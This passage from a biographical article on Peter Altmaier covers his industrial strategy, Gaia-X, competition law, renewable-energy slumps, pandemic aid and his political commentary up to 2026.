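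Officials prepared replies for Altmaier to use in the television debate of 7 March 2019. He was to say that the companies in the draft were only examples, that he did not intend to copy China, and that the 25 per cent was a commitment to industry, not a rigid target. The first reply fits the draft's wording, because Altmaier had written that the survival of "such enterprises" was in the national interest. The examples were still unfortunate, since ThyssenKrupp was in such difficulty that it dropped out of the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, that September.

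Altmaier presented the revised strategy on 29 November 2019. He no longer named individual companies as champions, played down the 25 per cent target, and gave much more space to small and medium-sized firms. He also put more emphasis on lower company taxes, cheaper energy and less bureaucracy, which business associations had demanded. The state could still buy shares in companies as a last resort, through KfW, and a committee of senior officials would examine urgent cases. The revision met many of the objections, but it also became a more conventional programme for business and less of an argument about when the state should intervene.

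### Gaia-X

At the Digital Summit in Dortmund on 29 October 2019, Altmaier presented plans for another European project, a data infrastructure soon known as Gaia-X, which he wanted to develop with France. In the joint statement (Lebreton, 2019, *Press Release on Franco-German common work*), he said that it would help Europeans "regain our digital sovereignty". Le Maire expected it to give companies more data for developing their algorithms.

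The plan for Gaia-X was for participants to agree on common technical rules and ways to prove who stores data, where, and under which law, not to create a single European cloud company. A manufacturer could then share selected data with its suppliers, or move from one cloud provider to another, without rebuilding its systems. Agence Europe reported that Altmaier called the project a "digital lunar shot" when he and Le Maire presented it on 4 June 2020.

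Twenty-two German and French companies and organisations founded an association in Brussels to run Gaia-X. They admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei as members, though not to the board. Supporters argued that European customers already used these providers and that common rules would achieve little without them. Critics said the project was losing its purpose, and the French cloud provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021.

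In 2025–26 Gaia-X is mainly a standards organisation that publishes specifications and checks whether services comply with them. Some industries have built data networks on related principles. The best known is Catena-X, in which German carmakers and their suppliers exchange data on parts and carbon emissions. These results are useful, but they have not changed who owns the infrastructure. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 per cent.

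### The competition law of 2021

Altmaier's ministry had more success with a law to restrain large companies than with its efforts to create them. The law, the tenth amendment to Germany's Competition Act, took effect on 19 January 2021. Until then, the Federal Cartel Office usually had to show that a company dominated a market and had abused its position there, which could take years. Under the new Section 19a, the office can first determine that a company is of "paramount significance" across several markets. It can then forbid certain practices, such as favouring the company's own products in search results or making it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. Appeals go directly to the Federal Court of Justice, which saves time.

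By September 2024 the office had applied this status to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The EU adopted similar rules in its Digital Markets Act of 2022. Van Scherpenberg had recommended this approach in 2019, arguing that internet platforms gain value with every user and that no industrial policy could dislodge established platforms, but competition policy could still limit their power.

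The law is less useful against concentration in AI. In 2023 the Cartel Office concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested in 2019.

### European AI companies in 2026

Nobody founded an "Airbus for AI". Mistral AI, which three French researchers started in Paris in 2023 to develop general-purpose models, comes closest to the idea. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in a financing round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. As Altmaier had hoped, a large European industrial company backed a European AI developer, but it did so by its own decision and without a government plan.

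Germany's best-known candidate for an "Airbus for AI", Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, raised money from German industry in 2023. A year later it shifted from competing with the makers of the largest models to making software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. Other European firms are strong in narrower fields, such as DeepL in translation and Helsing in defence, but American companies still make the most capable general models.

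The Economics Ministry now concentrates on the use of AI. In July 2026 its current head, Katherina Reiche, relaunched a network of companies, associations and researchers to make AI a standard part of industrial work by 2030, according to deutschland.de's *Reiche* (2026).

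## Energy policy, pandemic aid and his departure in 2021

Altmaier was responsible for renewable energy twice, as Environment Minister in 2012–13 and as Economics Minister from 2018. Construction of solar systems slumped during the first period, and construction of onshore wind turbines slumped during the second. Critics speak of the "Altmaier-Knick" (Altmaier dip), a term some use for both slumps together. The slumps had different causes, and Altmaier inherited a large part of each.

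### The solar cut of 2012

Under the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, the grid operator had to buy the electricity from a new solar system at a fixed price for 20 years. The price depended on when the system started running, so later cuts did not affect existing owners, as Diekmann, Kemfert and Neuhoff (2012) explained in *Solarstromförderung*. The electricity was worth much less on the market, and customers paid the difference through a surcharge on their bills. In 2013 the surcharge rose from 3.59 to 5.28 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year then paid about €185, up from €126. Diekmann and colleagues noted that the net cost was lower because additional solar power reduced the wholesale price.

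Between 2008 and 2012 the cost of a rooftop solar system fell by more than half. The guaranteed price fell more slowly, and owners rushed to finish their systems before each cut. In 2011 they installed 7.5 gigawatts (GW), more than twice the upper end of the government's target of 2.5 to 3.5 GW.

On 23 February 2012, three months before Altmaier took office, the ministers Norbert Röttgen and Philipp Rösler agreed on a steep one-off cut to solar subsidies, followed by smaller monthly cuts. Under their joint paper, *Ergebnispapier EU-Effizienzrichtlinie und Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz* (BMWi / BMU, 2012), the price paid per kilowatt-hour was to fall from 24.43 to 19.5 cents for small rooftop systems and from 17.94 to 13.5 cents for open-field systems. A family selling 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year from a new rooftop system would receive about €880 instead of €1,100. DW's *Berlin cuts solar subsidies*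 (2012) reported that the environmental group WWF called the cuts "hugely out of proportion".

Altmaier helped pass the cut, though he did not draft it. He was chief whip of the CDU/CSU when the governing parties brought the bill to the Bundestag in March. In May the states blocked it in the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, and he became minister in time for the final negotiations. The compromise of 27 June kept the one-off cut but raised the price for medium-sized rooftop systems to 18.5 cents, according to a ministry text in Wohnungswirtschaft heute's *Photovoltaik* (2012). It also dropped Röttgen's plan to lower the yearly target range from 2014. In exchange, it set an overall cap of 52 GW, after which new systems would receive no guaranteed payment. Altmaier had fought for such a cap, according to *Germany to pull plug on solar subsidies by 2018* (2013).

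The table shows the capacity added each year, in gigawatts (rounded), and the minister then responsible for renewable energy. The wind figures do not subtract old turbines that owners took down.

| Year | Solar | Onshore wind | Minister responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.4 | 1.6 | Röttgen |
| 2011 | 7.5 | 2.1 | Röttgen |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 2.4 | Röttgen, then Altmaier |
| 2013 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Altmaier |
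| 2014 | 1.9 | 4.8 | Sigmar Gabriel (SPD) |
| 2015 | 1.5 | 3.7 | Gabriel |
| 2016 | 1.5 | 4.6 | Gabriel |
| 2017 | 1.7 | 5.3 | Gabriel, then Brigitte Zypries (SPD) |
| 2018 | 2.9 | 2.4 | Zypries, then Altmaier |
| 2019 | 3.9 | 1.1 | Altmaier |
| 2020 | 4.9 | 1.4 | Altmaier |
| 2021 | 5.3 | 1.9 | Altmaier |

Altmaier regarded the fall in 2013 as a success. "The reform is working," he said in the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reform of photovoltaics support proves a great success* (2013). Construction was back within the target range, and the extra cost of new systems had dropped from about €2.2 billion for those built in 2010 to €300 million for those built in 2013. He expected solar power to need no guaranteed payments from 2017 or 2018 onwards. This was optimistic even by his own figures, because Germany had 34 GW of solar capacity at the time and would have reached the cap between 2018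 and 2020 at the intended pace.

From 2014 to 2017, however, when Altmaier was in the Chancellery, construction stayed well below the range. The 2012 cut had made new systems less profitable, but it does not explain the whole slump. Gabriel's 2014 reform also made owners of larger new systems pay part of the surcharge on electricity they used themselves, and an EU minimum price kept Chinese panels more expensive until 2018.

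Critics also blame Altmaier for the decline of the solar industry, which by their count shrank from 150,000 jobs to 40,000. The government's estimate started lower, at 110,900 jobs in 2011, and fell to 87,000 in 2012, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Situation und Perspektiven der ostdeutschen Solarindustrie* (2013). In the same reply, the government blamed worldwide overcapacity in panel production. The timing supports this explanation for manufacturers, since Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in April 2012, a record year for solar construction in Germany. But overcapacity does not explain job losses among installers, who depended on new orders in Germany regardless of who made the panels.

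Altmaier's next proposal was more clearly his own. In January 2013, eight months before an election, he called for a freeze on the surcharge until the end of 2014 and a limit on later increases. He wanted operators of existing systems to help pay for this, although the law had promised them a fixed price. pv magazine's *Germany's Federal Environment Minister cannot halt solar development* (2013), an opinion piece, called the plan "sloppily prepared" and predicted that he would fail. The plan failed because the states would not agree to it, and the surcharge rose to 6.24 cents in 2014.

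### The wind slump

When Altmaier returned to energy policy in March 2018, the solar market was recovering and the wind market was about to collapse. In 2016, under Gabriel, parliament had replaced fixed payments for larger wind projects with auctions won by the developers who asked for the least support. Many developers hurried to build under the old rules, which pushed construction to a record in 2017 and left fewer projects for later.

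In the auction rules, parliament also tried to protect local citizens' groups by letting them bid without a building permit and giving them four and a half years to build, two years longer than other bidders. Professional developers exploited this by setting up companies that met the definition, and in 2017 bidders classed as citizens' groups won well over 90 per cent of the capacity. Many of their turbines were never built. Parliament suspended the privilege for the 2018 auctions, but by then almost a full year's contracts had gone to projects that were years from completion.

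After that, too few projects had permits, and in 2019 developers won contracts for only about half the capacity on offer. Approval often took several years because authorities had to check the effects on protected birds, military flights and air navigation. Lawsuits held up more than 300 turbines. The states decided how much land to make available, and Bavaria had required since 2014 that a turbine stand at least ten times its height from the nearest homes. As economics minister, Altmaier could not remove most of these obstacles alone.

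But Altmaier added to the uncertainty in November 2019, when his ministry proposed a minimum distance of 1,000 metres between new turbines and even small groups of houses. The rule was meant to make wind power more acceptable to residents, but it would have removed a large part of the available land. After months of dispute, the coalition left the decision to the states in May 2020. The dispute also delayed the repeal of the 52 GW solar cap, a step the coalition had agreed on in September 2019. Parliament lifted the cap only in the summer of 2020, shortly before Germany reached it.

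Altmaier also planned for too little electricity. He wanted renewables to supply 65 per cent of consumption by 2030. In July 2021 his ministry raised its forecast of consumption in 2030 from about 580 terawatt-hours to between 645 and 665. At the middle of that range, meeting the target would take almost 50 terawatt-hours more renewable electricity, nearly half of what all onshore wind turbines in Germany generated in 2020. He had acknowledged in September 2020 that the government had acted too late on climate policy.

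The share of renewables in consumption rose during his term, from 36 per cent in 2017 to about 41 per cent in 2021, helped by turbines that developers had planned before he took office. Other ministers were responsible for the 2012 solar cut and the auction rules, but the solar cap and the proposed distance rule were largely his. He also had nearly four years to speed up permits.

### The coal report

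In July 2020 parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. According to Der Spiegel, Altmaier's ministry had withheld an expert report on the phase-out that was relevant to the law. Critics argue that publishing it earlier could have spared several villages in the Rhineland, where the energy company RWE was moving residents to make way for lignite mining.

The delay deprived members of parliament of evidence on a decision that was hard to reverse. Even without the delay, the report might not have saved the villages, because the law confirmed the need for the Garzweiler mine and many residents had already left. In October 2022 Robert Habeck, Altmaier's successor, agreed with RWE to end coal power in the Rhineland by 2030, which spared five villages but not the hamlet of Lützerath.

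### Pandemic aid

In March 2020 the federal government made up to €50 billion available for the self-employed and very small firms. Businesses with up to five employees could receive €9,000 and those with up to ten €15,000, to cover three months of costs. The states took the applications through their own websites and often paid within days, with few checks. In April, North Rhine-Westphalia had to suspend payments for about a week because criminals had copied its application page to steal data. States later demanded money back from many recipients, and courts in North Rhine-Westphalia ruled against some of these demands.

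When restaurants, hotels and theatres had to close again on 2 November 2020, Altmaier and Finance Minister Olaf Scholz promised them 75 per cent of their turnover from November 2019. The ministers expected this to cost about €10 billion for the month. Most firms needed a tax adviser, auditor or lawyer to apply for them on a federal website, which began accepting applications on 25 November. The federal government then paid an advance, and an authority or development bank in the firm's state checked the claim and paid the rest.

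A restaurant with a turnover of €40,000 in November 2019, for example, could claim €30,000. The advance covered up to half of this, but at first no more than €10,000. The ministry raised that limit to €50,000 in December after protests. The restaurant could not receive the rest before 12 January 2021, ten weeks after it had closed, because the software that the states needed to process the claims was not ready until then.

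Software was only one cause of the delays. The ministries had designed a new kind of aid within days and had to fit it to EU limits on subsidies. They also wanted stricter checks than in the spring. Fraud was a real risk, and in March 2021 the ministry stopped advance payments for several days because it suspected that applicants had used false identities. Scholz shared responsibility for the design, but Altmaier's ministry ran the application system, and he had promised quick help before the ministry could deliver it.

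The delays had much in common with the failure of the Online Access Act. Firms could apply online, but Germany had not connected the offices that processed the applications. Many companies already reported their turnover electronically to the tax authorities every month, but those authorities belong to the federal states and must keep tax data confidential. Advisers therefore entered the figures again on another website, where officials checked them. Germany also had no general system for paying money directly to every eligible business.

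Altmaier was quicker to use the state shareholdings he had proposed in his industrial strategy. In June 2020 the government agreed to buy about 23 per cent of the vaccine developer CureVac for €300 million, and it took 20 per cent of Lufthansa as part of a €9 billion rescue. CureVac's first vaccine failed in its main trial a year later. The state sold its last Lufthansa shares in 2022 at a profit of about €760 million.

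### Leaving parliament and government

In the federal election of 26 September 2021, Altmaier lost the constituency of Saarlouis to the Social Democrat Heiko Maas, then foreign minister, but won a seat through the CDU's list in the Saarland. The party-list vote determines how many seats each party gets overall. In 2021, a party's constituency winners took its seats first, and candidates from its state list filled the rest in a fixed order. The Social Democrats won all four constituencies in the Saarland, so every CDU member of parliament from the state came from the list.

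On 9 October Altmaier and Defence Minister Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer announced that they would give up their seats to make room for younger colleagues. Nadine Schön and Markus Uhl, the next two on the list, took their places. Altmaier had sat in the Bundestag for 27 years.

He remained a minister because members of the German government do not need a seat in parliament. On 26 October, the day the new Bundestag first met, his ministry concluded that the Russian gas pipeline Nord Stream 2 would not endanger Germany's energy supply. Habeck of the Greens took over the ministry on 8 December and withdrew this assessment on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

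### Since 2021

Altmaier has not returned to parliament or government, but in 2026 he has often commented on Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD. On the talk show *Markus Lanz* on 14 July, he warned that Germany could fail much as the Weimar Republic had if the coalition broke up (Löwe, 2026, *Peter Altmaier bei "Markus Lanz"*). He feared that no other majority would then be possible.

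The last Weimar coalition with a majority in parliament collapsed in 1930, and later chancellors governed through the president's emergency decrees. Germany's present constitution gives the president no comparable power, and the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a new one. These rules make a repeat of 1930 less likely, but a government can still lack the votes to pass its laws.

In the same programme Altmaier refused to criticise Merz personally and cited Merkel's example (Wittmann, *Schlechte Merz-Umfrage-Werte*, 2026). By the autumn he was less restrained, telling the broadcaster phoenix that voters were losing trust in the governing parties faster than ever before, according to *Peter Altmaier (CDU): Haben noch nie einen so schnellen Vertrauensverlust erlebt* (2026).

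He returned to Markus Lanz on 8 October, after the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt had elected a president from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), presumably with CDU votes. Altmaier said he was appalled, but he did not call for Merz's removal, according to Link (2026), in *„Markus Lanz“: Altmaier ruft „nicht zum Kanzlersturz auf“*. He made some unflattering remarks about the chancellor and called the term "firewall", the usual name for the CDU's refusal to work with the AfD, problematic, as Wittmann (2026) wrote in *Ist Friedrich Merz ein Profi?*

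In a newspaper interview with Frank, *Peter Altmaier warnt vor Staatskrise durch Verlustängste*, he also warned of a state crisis and demanded faster relief for business and much quicker cuts in bureaucracy. He had tried to reduce bureaucracy while in office, with a law that took effect in 2020 and was expected to save companies about €1.1 billion a year. A search of recent news coverage found no statement by him on AI since he left the government.
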